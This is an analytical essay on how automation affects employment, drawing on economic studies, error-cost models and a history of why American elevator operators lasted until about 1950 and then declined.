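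Partial automation is therefore only a limited comfort to workers. People still had jobs producing pages after desktop publishing, but typesetters had to learn another occupation to get one. Designers also had trouble keeping up. Bessen describes how they had to learn web design and then design for phones, mostly on the job because schools couldn't change their courses fast enough. The best-paid tenth came to earn six-figure salaries, while the median designer's wage stagnated for thirty years.

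### Bessen's estimates for 1980 to 2013

Weavers and tellers could be exceptions. Bessen mentions others, including supermarket cashiers, whose numbers grew after barcode scanners cut checkout times by 18 to 19 per cent, but examples can be chosen to suit an argument. A statistical study of 317 US occupations between 1980 and 2013 provides more systematic evidence.

Bessen measured automation by the share of workers in each occupation who used a computer, and compared it with how fast employment grew. In the average occupation, where 42 per cent of workers used computers, computer use was associated with employment growing about 1.7 per cent a year faster, after allowing for how easily employers could move the work abroad. But employment in an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers, as one would expect if designers with computers were taking work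 from typesetters. Including this effect reduced the gain to 0.45 per cent a year, or about 16 per cent more jobs over 33 years, compared with about 74 per cent at the higher rate.

The averages don't show how the effect differed by pay. In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, where only 17 per cent of workers used computers, the combined effect was a loss of 0.43 per cent a year, while better-paid occupations gained.

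Bessen says that the association between computer use and occupational growth is "not necessarily causal" and that some other factor may have made computer-using occupations grow. Demand for educated workers is an obvious candidate. An employer who needed more engineers would have hired them and bought them computers, whether or not the computers increased the need for engineers.

Bessen tested one alternative explanation, that growing occupations bought more computers. Computer use in one decade helped to predict job growth in the next, but job growth did not help to predict later computer use. This makes it less likely that growth was causing computer use, but a third factor could still have driven both.

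Bessen also measured computer use rather than how many tasks computers had taken over, and his measure has a correlation of only 0.45 with experts' ratings of how automated each occupation is. If a computer takes over a clerk's whole job, that clerk never appears in the data as a computer user. Bessen also left out 24 occupations that were missing from the lists in some years. They made up less than 3 per cent of the workforce, and some were probably missing only because the Census Bureau had changed its categories, but any occupation that had completely disappeared would have been among them. The study is good evidence that computers did not cause large overall job losses before 2013, but much weaker evidence that they caused the gains.

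### Which tasks the machine takes

Even where automation increases the number of workers in an occupation, they may be worse off. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that pay and employment often move in opposite directions, and that which one rises depends on whether machines take over the occupation's expert tasks or its simple ones.

In their model, a worker has to be able to do every task that machines haven't taken over, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation. If machines take over that task, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. If machines take over the simple tasks instead, the remaining workers spend their time on the difficult ones. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls.

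Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They judged how expert a task was by the words in its description, on the theory that specialised work needs rare words particular to its field. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling pay and rising employment relative to the rest of the economy, and occupations that lost simple tasks tended to have the reverse. The number of tasks mattered separately, since occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

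Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Software took over the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problems that needed judgement. These clerks' average pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their number nearly tripled, from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

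As with accounting clerks, proofreaders' pay rose and their numbers fell. In 1977, one of their tasks was to place the proof and the original side by side on a reading board, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025). By 2018, that task had gone and proofreaders had taken on more demanding work on grammar and composition.

Taxi drivers followed the opposite pattern. Thompson told MIT Sloan that they had once relied on a deep knowledge of local streets, which navigation software made much less valuable. Autor's lecture slides, published by MIT (2026), show the number of drivers rising by 209 per cent between 2000 and 2018 while their relative wages fell by 5 per cent. But Wladawsky-Berger (2025) points out that Uber and similar services in effect deregulated the trade, since their drivers needed neither a taxi medallion nor a chauffeur's licence.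 As with bank branches, the rules changed along with the technology, so it's hard to say how much of the growth each caused.

The direction can also change within one occupation. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software first took over the thinking and left people the physical work. Robots are now starting to do that physical work, which could make the remaining jobs more technical, better paid and scarcer.

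Bessen's account offers a different explanation for some of these cases. There may be fewer accounting clerks because software made each one more productive and businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, rather than because fewer people could do the harder work. Autor and Thompson accept that this is plausible. Their model rules it out only because they assume that demand for each occupation's work has an elasticity above one. According to Bessen's evidence, that stopped being true of cloth, steel and cars long ago.

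## The case that complexity and the cost of mistakes protect jobs, and the case against

Demand determines how many people employers need for the work that machines don't do, but it doesn't explain why any such work remains. The usual explanation, that the rest of the job is too complex or too risky to hand over, combines three separate arguments. The first is that people can't write down how they do some tasks, so nobody can program a machine to do them. The second is that a job with many tasks survives as long as machines can't do all of them. The third is that some mistakes are so serious that employers keep a person in place to avoid them.

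The arguments from complexity and from the harm mistakes cause can lead to different conclusions about the same task. Tidying a cupboard is hard to program, but doing it badly causes little harm. Calculating a drug dose from a patient's weight is simple arithmetic, but a mistake can kill the patient.

### Tasks that nobody can put into rules

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. The word is slightly misleading, because a routine task in this sense can be very hard for people, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers. Most adults can drive through city traffic and read the handwriting on a cheque, but neither task is routine by this definition.

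Their first example of a rule-following machine is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. Later computers were far faster, but a programmer still had to specify in advance what they should do in every situation.

People can do many tasks without being able to state the rules they follow, such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or recognising a bird from a glimpse. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) names this obstacle to automation after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Autor thinks it also explains why engineers automated formal reasoning before sight and movement. People invented arithmetic and logic as explicit procedures, but they evolved the ability to see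 and move, and have never had to spell out how it works.

The record up to the end of the twentieth century fits this well. Autor and colleagues combined official job descriptions with data on who held those jobs from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, Americans did less routine work and more nonroutine problem-solving and communication, and the shift was concentrated in industries that were adopting computers quickly. The shift was hardly present in the 1960s, before computers were common.

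This is good evidence about machines that follow rules but little evidence about machines that learn from examples, which were still a minor topic in 2003.

### Jobs that survive because one task remains

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, illustrated the argument about bundles with a gardener's job. According to *Our misplaced fear of job-stealing robots* (Snyder, 2019), he pointed out that machines can easily mow and water a lawn, but that pruning roses, raking leaves and dealing with pests would be too expensive to automate or beyond machines' abilities.

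The example shows that the occupation of gardener will survive, but gardeners could still lose hours. Roses grow just as well when a machine cuts the grass, so a household can buy the machine and hire the gardener for less time. A bundle of tasks protects workers better when splitting it up would make the result worse. Autor describes a telephone support technician who only reads aloud from a screen. The software holds the technical knowledge and the person does the talking, which callers find maddening because nobody on the line can solve a problem.

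*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, models this difference. In the model, AI's effect on an occupation depends both on how many of its tasks AI can do and on how costly the tasks are to separate. Notes on a talk at Princeton list several things that can keep tasks bundled: workers may need to coordinate actions closely, doing one task may teach them something they need for another, or an employer may be able to judge only the combined result.

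A bottleneck is the extreme case, because the whole output then depends on one task. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones notes that a computer can finish in a minute a statistical regression that would take Jones a lifetime by hand. Economics hasn't advanced nearly as much, because other parts of research are still slow. Jones expects people who can do such slow but necessary tasks to keep earning a good living. Jones also wants AI to be very good at whatever it takes over, because if it is only slightly better than a worker, its output doesn't become much cheaper and there is little gain to offset the lost job.

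### The arithmetic of many steps

The standard mathematical version of the bottleneck comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. Kremer named it after the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task has a quality between zero and one, which is the share of the product's full value that one can expect to remain after a worker has done it. The value of the product depends on all the qualities multiplied together:

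value ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a product takes 100 steps to make and is worthless if any step fails. If a machine succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. A machine that seems reliable at each step would therefore make a worthless product nearly two times in three.

The same arithmetic explains why a remaining worker can become more valuable. Suppose a person does the last of 100 steps and could raise its success rate from 99 to 100 per cent by taking more care. If each of the other 99 steps also succeeds 99 per cent of the time, this care raises the success rate of the whole product by less than 0.4 percentage points. If machines do those 99 steps perfectly, it adds a full percentage point, about 2.7 times as much.

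Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to Kremer's model. A worker who hands some tasks to a machine can spend longer on the others and do them better. The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A worker with h hours divides them equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. A machine then takes over k tasks and does each at quality θ. Output changes as follows:

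before: (ah/n)^n

after: θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

For example, suppose a worker does four tasks, each at a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, and their quality rises to 4/3. The product of those three is 2.37, so the firm's output rises as long as the machine's quality is above 0.42, which is less than half the worker's quality at that task.

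This result relies on the generous assumption that a third more time makes the work a third better. An accountant who checks the same figures for longer soon stops finding mistakes. Even where output per worker rises, employers need more workers only if demand is elastic enough. But the model gives a good reason to distrust forecasts that only count the tasks AI can do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such counts overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another.

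Some historical evidence also supports the argument. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of the tasks in each census occupation. A language model had written these descriptions for every decade from 1850 to 2010. Employment grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks closely resembled new inventions. Among occupations with the same average resemblance, however, employment grew faster where the inventions affected only a few tasks. The pattern held in most periods but not between 1880 and 1920, when the definitions of many occupations were changing.

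### How the cost of a mistake enters the decision

Many people believe that costly mistakes keep humans in a job, but few explain why. Kremer gives part of the reason in a version of the O-ring model where workers act one after another. A mistake at the end ruins more finished work than a mistake at the start, so the workers least likely to make one do the last stages. In Rembrandt's workshop, for example, one assistant would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of the figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands.

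Kremer was comparing people with other people. A simple inequality extends the idea to a choice between a person and a machine. Let w be the cost of having a person do a task and m the cost of having a machine do it. Let p_h and p_m be how often each makes an error, and let C be the cost of an error. An employer who wants the lowest average cost automates when:

m + p_m·C < w + p_h·C

Rearranging gives the highest error rate the employer will accept from the machine:

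p_m < p_h + (w − m)/C

Suppose, using invented figures, that a person costs $20 a task and errs 0.1 per cent of the time, while a machine costs $5 a task. If an error costs $10,000, the employer saves money by using the machine as long as it errs less than 0.25 per cent of the time, two and a half times the person's rate. If an error costs $1 million, the limit falls to 0.1015 per cent, so the machine has to err almost as rarely as the person.

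Wages hardly matter in the expensive case, where doubling the person's pay to $40 raises the limit only to 0.1035 per cent. Low wages gave Nissan a reason to use fewer robots in India than in Japan, but where mistakes are ruinous, a good safety record protects workers much more than low wages do.

### Machines that learn, and work redesigned to suit them

The case against starts with Polanyi's paradox, because programmers no longer have to know the rules for a task to automate it. Autor gives the example of recognising a chair. A programmer might start by defining a chair as something with legs, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no back and some have no legs, and a looser rule would include tables. Machine learning avoids this problem. Engineers show the system many labelled pictures, and it works out statistically which features make an object likely to be a chair.

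Autor reported in 2014 that computer scientists disagreed about how far this would go. Some expected it to match or exceed human ability with more data and computing power. Others suspected that it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. So far the optimists have been closer to right. Machines now drive through city traffic and read handwriting, the two tasks that Autor, Levy and Murnane gave in 2003 as examples of what computers could not do. In his March 2026 lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor presents tacit knowledge as what separates AI from traditional computing. The patents that Liu and colleagues studied also suggest that mental work was losing its protection well before modern AI. Inventions related to an occupation's cognitive tasks were associated with rising employment until the 1960s and with falling employment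 afterwards.

Engineers can also change the work until the difficult part hardly matters. Autor and colleagues credit Herbert Simon with observing in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Cars can't cross most natural ground, so people paved an area of the United States about the size of Ohio. Robots fit windscreens on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but repair firms still send a technician to replace a broken windscreen.

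Autor's most detailed example is Kiva Systems, a warehouse robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. Before Kiva, workers ran and climbed among the shelves to find each item, which no robot could do. Kiva's robots instead slid under whole shelving units and carried them to a worker, who picked out the item that a laser pointed to. Workers no longer had to search for anything, but they still did the hard task of handling all the goods.

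Autor, Levy and Murnane call it a fallacy to think that a machine must copy everything a worker does. Cash machines, for instance, never needed to check signatures or make polite conversation.

When work is redesigned around AI, the AI can take over even tasks that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who asks an AI system to fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and then checks only the report. The person makes one check however many steps the AI performs. Giving a middle step back to a person, even one who would do it better, would break the chain of AI steps and require another check.

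A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a job has three steps, and a person would charge $10 each for the first and last and $4 for the middle one. The AI succeeds 95 per cent of the time at the first and last steps and 90 per cent of the time at the middle one. Each check of its work costs $5, and when a check fails, the AI repeats the work and somebody checks it again. On its own, the middle step is cheaper for a person to do, because checking the AI's attempts would cost $5.56 on average. Using a person for that step and AI for the other two costs an average of $14.53. But if the AI does all three steps in a row and somebody checks only the final result, it succeeds 81 per cent of the time and checking costs an average of $6.16.

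Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on how people use AI. AI was more likely to do a given kind of step when it was also doing the steps next to it. They used a language model to guess the order of the steps in one of their two datasets, but the results were similar in the other, where practitioners had recorded the order. This weakens the bottleneck argument but doesn't refute it. In the paper's model, a person is still at the end of every chain, though possibly a less skilled one, hired to check the work.

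### How quickly the protection could end

Having many steps protects a job less as machines improve. If a machine gets each of 100 steps right 99 per cent of the time, it gets the whole job right 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to 90 per cent, and at 99.99 per cent, to 99 per cent. An occupation could therefore look safe for years and then lose its protection over a fairly small range of improvement.

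Employers' incentives could make the change even more sudden. The aleximas newsletter gives the example of a firm that would have to spend $10 million to automate one of a worker's tasks. The firm would save the whole wage if that were the only task left, but would still have to employ somebody if 19 others remained. Jobs built around very few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, are therefore at more risk than their share of automatable tasks suggests. One reader drew a bleaker conclusion for office workers, who would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

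Autor considers what would happen if machines could do every task in the economy. As long as some tasks need people, the value of their work rises with total output. If no task needs them, an hour of labour is worth only as much as the computing needed to replace it. There would still be plenty of work to do, but the economy wouldn't depend on people doing it.

*Data-Driven Automation* models an economy that can become fully automated, but it gives a reason to expect this to happen slowly. In the model, people's share of tasks eventually falls as a power law. If the share halved each time the elapsed time doubled, for instance, a fall from a half to a quarter might take ten years and the next halving would take twenty. This result applies to the whole economy, so a particular occupation could still disappear quickly.

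### When a costly mistake favours the machine

A high cost of error also stops protecting jobs once machines make fewer errors than people do. However large C becomes, the highest acceptable error rate for the machine never falls below the person's own, so the machine only has to be about as safe as the worker.

The table continues the illustration. It shows what the employer gains on each task by automating if a person costs $20 and errs 0.1 per cent of the time, and a machine costs $5.

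| Cost of an error | Machine errs 0.2% of the time | Machine errs 0.05% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $14.90 | $15.05 |
| $10,000 | $5 | $20 |
| $1 million | −$985 | $515 |

When an error costs $1 million, the less reliable machine loses the employer $985 a task and the more reliable one gains $515. Of that gain, $500 comes from avoiding errors and $15 from lower running costs. Once a machine is more reliable than the person, the high stakes that kept the person in the job become the main reason to replace them. By Kremer's reasoning, the most reliable worker should do the stage where mistakes are most expensive, so if that worker is a machine, it should paint the face and hands.

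### Liability, rare failures and someone to answer for the result

The inequality leaves out several things that could keep people in these jobs longer. For example, it assumes that an error costs the employer the same amount whether a person or a machine makes it. But a court might treat a nurse's slip as an accident and a machine's as a defect the company should have found. In the illustration, if a person's error costs the employer $1 million but a machine's costs more than $2.03 million, the employer keeps the person even though the machine errs half as often. Legislators and courts can remove this obstacle, and they could also come to blame employers who use a person when a safer machine is available.

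Liability rules can also speed up automation if the employer doesn't pay for most of the harm. Costly mistakes protect a job only to the extent that whoever decides whether to automate bears the cost. Suppose a machine saves $15 a task but errs 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for a worker. Each error does $1 million of damage, of which the firm pays $10,000 and the victims bear the rest. Switching to the machine gains the firm $5 a task, but the firm and its victims together lose $985.

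A second difficulty is proving that a machine errs less often than people do, which takes more testing when people rarely make mistakes. By a statistical rule of thumb, a tester who sees no errors in N tasks can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/N. Showing that a machine errs less than once in a thousand tasks therefore takes about 3,000 tasks without an error, which is easy enough. If people make a fatal mistake only once in ten million tasks, showing that a machine does better takes about 30 million tasks without a fatal mistake, and a major change to the software arguably means starting again.

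Average error rates can also mislead. If machine learning does miss the most important exceptions, a machine could make half as many mistakes as a person and still do more damage. Kremer's model assumes that workers' mistakes are independent, but copies of the same program share faults and may all fail on the same day. If one bad day could bankrupt a company, the company has good reason to want a machine to be much safer than a person before relying on it.

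The last reply is that somebody has to be accountable for the result. A patient can sue a doctor and a hospital can dismiss one, but there is no use in punishing a machine. In *Messy Jobs*, Garicano, Li and Wu list accountability among the parts of a job that machines struggle with. Briefly's summary of their research, *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, cites a job in which one person must assume liability for all the tasks as one example of a strong bundle.

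That seems right, and better machines wouldn't change it. But it protects fewer jobs than it might appear to, because the person who answers for the work doesn't have to do it and may be able to answer for the output of many machines. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a bundle can preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert one that used to supply part of the work. For example, a senior lawyer might keep signing contracts after the firm stops hiring juniors to draft them.

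### What each side should expect from the historical cases

If the difficulty of stating rules protects a job, human computers should have been among the first to lose their jobs, however clever they were, because arithmetic follows explicit rules. Drivers and radiologists depend on sight and judgement, so they should have been safe until machines could learn from examples. If the number of tasks in a job matters most, elevator operators should have been vulnerable because they had few, and radiologists should be safer than drivers because they do more than read scans.

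If the risk of harmful mistakes protects jobs, people should keep them longest where lives are at stake, even when the work is simple. Elevators are a good test because running one was easy but an accident could kill. Critics of this view should expect operators to have lasted only until the public and building owners accepted that automatic elevators were at least as safe.

Aircraft are probably the best test of whether anything beyond safety keeps people in a job. If the serious consequences of mistakes only delay replacement, pilots' jobs should disappear once automatic systems have a clearly better safety record than pilots do. If passengers, insurers and regulators also want a person to be accountable for the flight, those jobs should last well beyond that point, though perhaps with fewer pilots in each cockpit.

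## Elevator operators: why a simple job outlasted the machine that could do it

The number of elevator operators in the United States kept rising until about 1950, long after engineers had automated most of the work, and then fell quickly. The job was simple but dangerous, and neither fact explains very well why it ended when it did.

Two practical problems probably did more to keep elevator operators employed than passengers' fear of riding alone. Until about 1950, no machine could coordinate a group of busy elevators, and someone also had to attend to the doors. Some passengers were certainly uneasy, and the popular explanation is that they were too frightened to ride alone until a 1945 strike in New York forced them to.

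### What operators did

The operator of an early electric elevator moved a lever to start the car, then controlled its speed and stopped it by hand. Stopping level with the floor took good timing. The operator also opened and closed the doors, watched for signals from people waiting on other floors and called out the stops. In department stores, operators announced what each floor sold. Marshall Field's in Chicago sent its women operators on an eight-week course that covered dress, make-up and clear speech.

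Most people could learn the mechanical part of the job quickly. During a strike in 1920, W. T. Ropes, who represented New York building owners, said that a new operator needed only several hours' training. Ropes was arguing that the strikers didn't deserve a raise, so he may have understated it, but the city didn't require much more. *Article 14. Elevators* (1938), part of New York City's building code, required operators to be at least eighteen and have some experience or instruction. Employers also had to give them 19 instructions, many of them for when something went wrong. If a car refused to stop, for example, the operator had to stay aboard and rely on the automatic brakes.

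### Most deaths happened at the doors

*Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks* (Oakes and Dickinson, 1921), a study for the US Bureau of Standards, records 721 elevator deaths in Manhattan between 1907 and 1918, or about 60 a year. Moving cars crushed 335 of the victims against the sill or frame of a landing door, and another 292 fell down the shaft. These two kinds of accident caused 87 per cent of the deaths in Manhattan and 80 per cent in Chicago and the surrounding county, where 401 people died in elevator accidents between December 1904 and March 1916.

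These totals include freight elevators, which were often open platforms and more dangerous. But doors also accounted for 85 per cent of public elevator accidents around the time the Woolworth Building opened in 1913, according to Li (2017) in *Gearless Traction Elevator*. Careless operators sometimes left doors unlocked or started the car while people were still getting on or off.

The historian Lee Gray studied more than 1,000 accident descriptions for Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019) and found that human error caused far more accidents than mechanical failure. One victim, Frank Parkhurst, was waiting on the seventh floor of Chicago's Reliance Building in 1906 when he saw the doors half open and stepped through, but the car was a floor below.

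An interlock could have prevented that death. This device stops the car from leaving until the landing door is closed and locked, and keeps the door locked when the car isn't there. Oakes and Dickinson estimated that 73.8 per cent of fatal accidents to the public happened because there was no interlock. In Philadelphia, where the law required interlocks on passenger elevators, no passenger or operator died on an electric elevator in 1918.

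New York had no such requirement at the time, and in one uptown district only 7.5 per cent of the landings that inspectors visited had such a device. People also sometimes switched the devices off. In another uptown inspection, 29 per cent of landings were unprotected only because somebody had left the emergency override on. Gray notes in Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics* that no national rules on elevator safety devices existed before the 1920s.

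The danger therefore gave owners a reason to install a machine as well as to employ a careful person. The interlock took over the most safety-critical part of the operator's job, checking that the door was shut, decades before elevators ran without operators. It didn't shut the door, so somebody still had to do that.

### How engineers automated the job

In 1886 the Boston engineer John Clark applied for a patent on an elevator with an up button and a down button. The rider had to keep pressing until the car arrived. Five years later Andrew Coyle of Washington designed a system with a button for each floor, so one press sent the car to the right landing. According to Gray in Elevator World, the electrical engineer Cyprien Mailloux intended his 1895 system for "unskilled persons", particularly in private houses.

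These elevators suited a house or a small apartment building, but passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, and the car could stop accurately only if it moved slowly. It also answered only one call at a time, so anyone else had to wait until the first trip was over.

Engineers solved the second problem in the early 1920s with automatic levelling. As a fast car approached the landing, its main motor cut out and a smaller one brought it level with the floor. The operator no longer needed good timing, which had probably been the hardest part of the job to learn.

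In 1925 a team at Otis led by David Lindquist applied for patents on two ways of handling many calls at once. The first, signal control, still used an operator. Passengers named their floors and the operator pressed the buttons, closed the doors and moved a lever to start the car. The car then stopped by itself for those floors and for anyone waiting in the direction of travel. In a version for department stores, the car stopped at every floor and reversed at the top, so the operator only started it, worked the doors and told shoppers what they could buy.

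The second system, collective control, used mostly the same components, according to Elevator World, but passengers pressed the floor buttons themselves. So by 1925 Otis engineers had designed a fast elevator that could serve several passengers on one trip without an operator.

*The Evolution of Elevators*, by the Otis engineer Nichols, gives the later dates of 1948 for automatic doors and 1950 for the first operatorless elevator, at the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. That was evidently only the first in a large office building, since people had been running elevators in their own houses for over fifty years.

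| Date | New equipment | What a person in the car still did |
|---|---|---|
| 1886–1895 | Push buttons | Worked the doors, and had the car to themselves for one trip |
| Early 1920s | Automatic levelling | Started the car, chose its stops and worked the doors |
| Mid-1920s | Signal control | Pressed floor buttons, started the car and worked the doors |
| Mid-1920s | Collective control | Pressed a floor button and worked the doors |
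| 1948 | Automatic doors | Pressed a floor button, or started the car on a starter's signal in busy buildings |
| About 1950 | Automatic control of a group of cars | Pressed a floor button |

It is unclear exactly when elevator doors became automatic. Most American buildings still had manual doors in the early 1920s, according to Elevator World's *The M-C-K Automatic Safety*, but by the middle of the decade manufacturers also offered motors for them. On elevators with an operator, the doors opened automatically and the operator closed them with a lever. Otis didn't fit power doors to its passenger-run elevators, and Gray suspects that the doors of the time weren't advanced enough to be safe without an operator. The 1948 doors were presumably the first that Otis trusted to close by themselves when crowds were using the elevator.

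### Why a busy tower was harder than an apartment house

Suppose six people in a lobby want six different floors, and each round trip takes a minute. With the push-button system of the 1890s, the last person would wait five minutes to board. An elevator with collective control could take all six in one trip, which was good enough for a building with one or two elevators. If a building had two, Otis could connect them so that the second started only when the first had a certain number of calls.

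A large office building might have twenty elevators, and somebody had to coordinate them. Gray, interviewed for *What Elevators Teach Us About Technology, Design, and Human Behavior* (Goldstein, 2024), describes how an employee called a starter told operators when to leave by pointing at them or lighting a signal in the car. In the Woolworth Building, which had 27 public elevators, Li describes a dispatcher who followed the cars on a board of lamps and could telephone each operator. If a car was too full to stop for somebody, the dispatcher passed the call to the next car.

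Without such coordination, elevators tend to bunch up. The car in front stops for most of the waiting passengers, which slows it down until the next car catches up. If eight cars each take four minutes for a round trip and are evenly spaced, one leaves the lobby every 30 seconds and people wait 15 seconds on average. If all eight travel together, the average wait is two minutes. The right pattern also changes during the day, because most people go up in the morning and down in the evening.

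Gray says that owners depended on people to run groups of elevators until the early 1950s, when the first automatic systems could do it using preset programs. Once those systems were reliable, owners could do without operators.

This explanation seems right but incomplete. A starter could in principle have pressed a button to send off a car without an operator, as long as somebody had closed the doors. Elevator World lists eight steps that passengers had to follow on early operatorless elevators, four of which were opening or closing doors. With an interlock, a passenger who walked away without closing the door left the car stranded. Mailloux had seen this problem in 1895 and designed an alarm that other passengers could sound at the landing where the car was stuck. Stranded cars were a nuisance in an apartment house, but in an office tower where each car made 300 stops a day, one forgetful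 passenger in every hundred stops would strand each car three times a day.

Elevators had lacked automatic doors and automatic coordination, and both arrived within about two years of the Dallas installation. Operators had handled these tasks with little extra effort because they were already in the car and could follow instructions.

### The 1945 strike and the frightened passenger

Henn (2015) told the popular story on American public radio in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*. In this version, driverless elevators arrived in 1900 and people hated them. When New York's operators went on strike in 1945, building owners demanded a change. Manufacturers won passengers over with a recorded voice, a red stop button and advertisements that showed children and grandmothers riding safely.

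In *Working Class New York*, Freeman (2021) reports that 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers walked out of commercial buildings on 24 September 1945. For a week, more than one and a half million people stayed at home or milled around the streets. Freeman estimates that the strike cost the economy about $100 million and reduced federal tax collections by $8 million a day. Henn gives the $100 million as lost taxes, probably by mistake, since a week at $8 million a day comes to only $56 million. After five days, Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favoured the strikers.

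These figures exaggerate how much the city depended on elevator operators. About a quarter of a million garment workers stayed out because of an unwritten law against crossing a picket line. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on this strike and a dockworkers' strike that followed it, argues that this kind of solidarity gave the strikers much of their power. The garment workers would have stayed out even if the elevators had been push-button, as long as doormen and porters were picketing the same buildings.

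The timing also doesn't fit the claim that the 1945 strike finished elevator operators. The union leader Thomas Shortman estimated that New York had 35,000 of them in 1950, according to a newspaper item reproduced as Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The first operatorless office building was in Dallas, not New York. New York's operators had also struck in 1920, when their union counted 17,000 people out, and owners kept employing them for decades afterward. The 1945 strike may well have made owners keener to replace their operators, and the arbitrator's terms presumably made operators more expensive, but owners of large buildings couldn't replace them until the equipment existed.

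The evidence that passengers were afraid is also weaker than the story suggests. Gray describes passengers at Lever House, an early New York skyscraper with automatic elevators, who stepped into the car, saw no operator and stepped out again, but told Goldstein that "people got over that pretty quickly". The passenger's panel in Otis's 1925 design already had a safety switch that cut the power, so manufacturers did not invent the stop button to calm people after the strike.

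Dual control, a compromise that owners of busy buildings used in the 1920s, is better evidence. An operator ran the elevator during the morning, noon and evening rush hours, and passengers ran it themselves the rest of the time. This suggests that owners employed operators mainly to move crowds. If the main reason had been fear, owners would have wanted operators most at quiet times, when a nervous passenger was likely to be alone.

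In *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, Miller (2026), who writes about driverless vehicles, also rejects the popular story, despite having told it before. Miller agrees that about 25 years separated the first elevator that could run itself from the first office tower that used such elevators, but attributes the end of the gap to four ordinary forces rather than to the strike. Henn's delay is twice as long because Henn starts from the elevators of 1900, which couldn't have served an office tower however much people trusted them.

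### Wages, rules and the cost of conversion

New equipment allowed the change to begin around 1950, but how fast it spread depended more on money. Although signal control had made operators more productive, every car still needed one, so the owner saved a wage only when the operator's last task was automated.

That saving was small in the 1920s. According to Elevator World, an Otis representative told building managers in 1927 that two apartment-house elevators running day and night needed four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year.

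By the 1960s it was much larger. The Empire State Building employed 100 operators for its 74 elevators in 1963. Its managers planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators by the end of 1965, dismiss 65 operators and recover the cost within five years. A rough payback calculation shows what they must have assumed:

$2,000,000 ÷ 5 years = $400,000 saved a year

$400,000 ÷ 65 operators ≈ $6,150 per operator a year

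Consumer prices rose by about three quarters between 1927 and 1963, so an operator at the 1927 rate would have cost roughly $1,750 in 1963 money. The same conversion would then have taken between 17 and 18 years to pay for itself, even without counting interest. The comparison is rough because apartment-house operators probably earned less than those in a famous skyscraper, and the managers may have counted other savings. But it suggests that rising wages turned conversion from a poor investment into a good one.

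Automatic elevators were easier to choose for new buildings, since the owners had to buy elevators anyway and paid only the extra cost of automatic ones. Few office towers went up during the Depression and the Second World War, and this shortage of new buildings probably prolonged the delay in adopting automatic elevators. Lever House did without operators when it was new, whereas the Empire State Building, which opened in 1931, kept its operators until the 1960s.

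Building codes seem to have mattered less. New York's 1938 code defined self-service elevators and three kinds of automatic operation, so the city evidently allowed them in at least some buildings. The code may even have helped by making the equipment more trustworthy. To pass the city's endurance test, an interlock had to work 100,000 times without failing.

The union's influence is harder to judge. It could shut down Manhattan's business districts for a week and win better terms, but higher pay also made it more profitable to replace its members. By 1963 it apparently couldn't prevent plans for 65 dismissals at the Empire State Building. Shortman expected the elevator operator to be "a thing of the past" in New York within a decade.

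### The decline in New York and the people who lost their jobs

Shortman estimated that 10,000 operators were left in the city in 1963. If his figures are right, New York lost 71 per cent of its operators in 13 years, or about 9 per cent a year, faster than the decline in the national census figures. His forecast was only slightly too pessimistic, since in 2017 more than fifty buildings in the city, most of them Manhattan apartment houses, still had manual elevators with operators.

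Men held most of these jobs until the world wars, when employers advertised for women. About 900 of the 1920 strikers were women. The first person police arrested in the 1945 strike was Evelyn Wensel, a twenty-year-old operator from the Bronx who had slapped and punched her replacement. Some employers gave the job to people who couldn't do heavier work, such as injured veterans. In the 1920s, some night operators in New York worked 84 hours a week with no day off.

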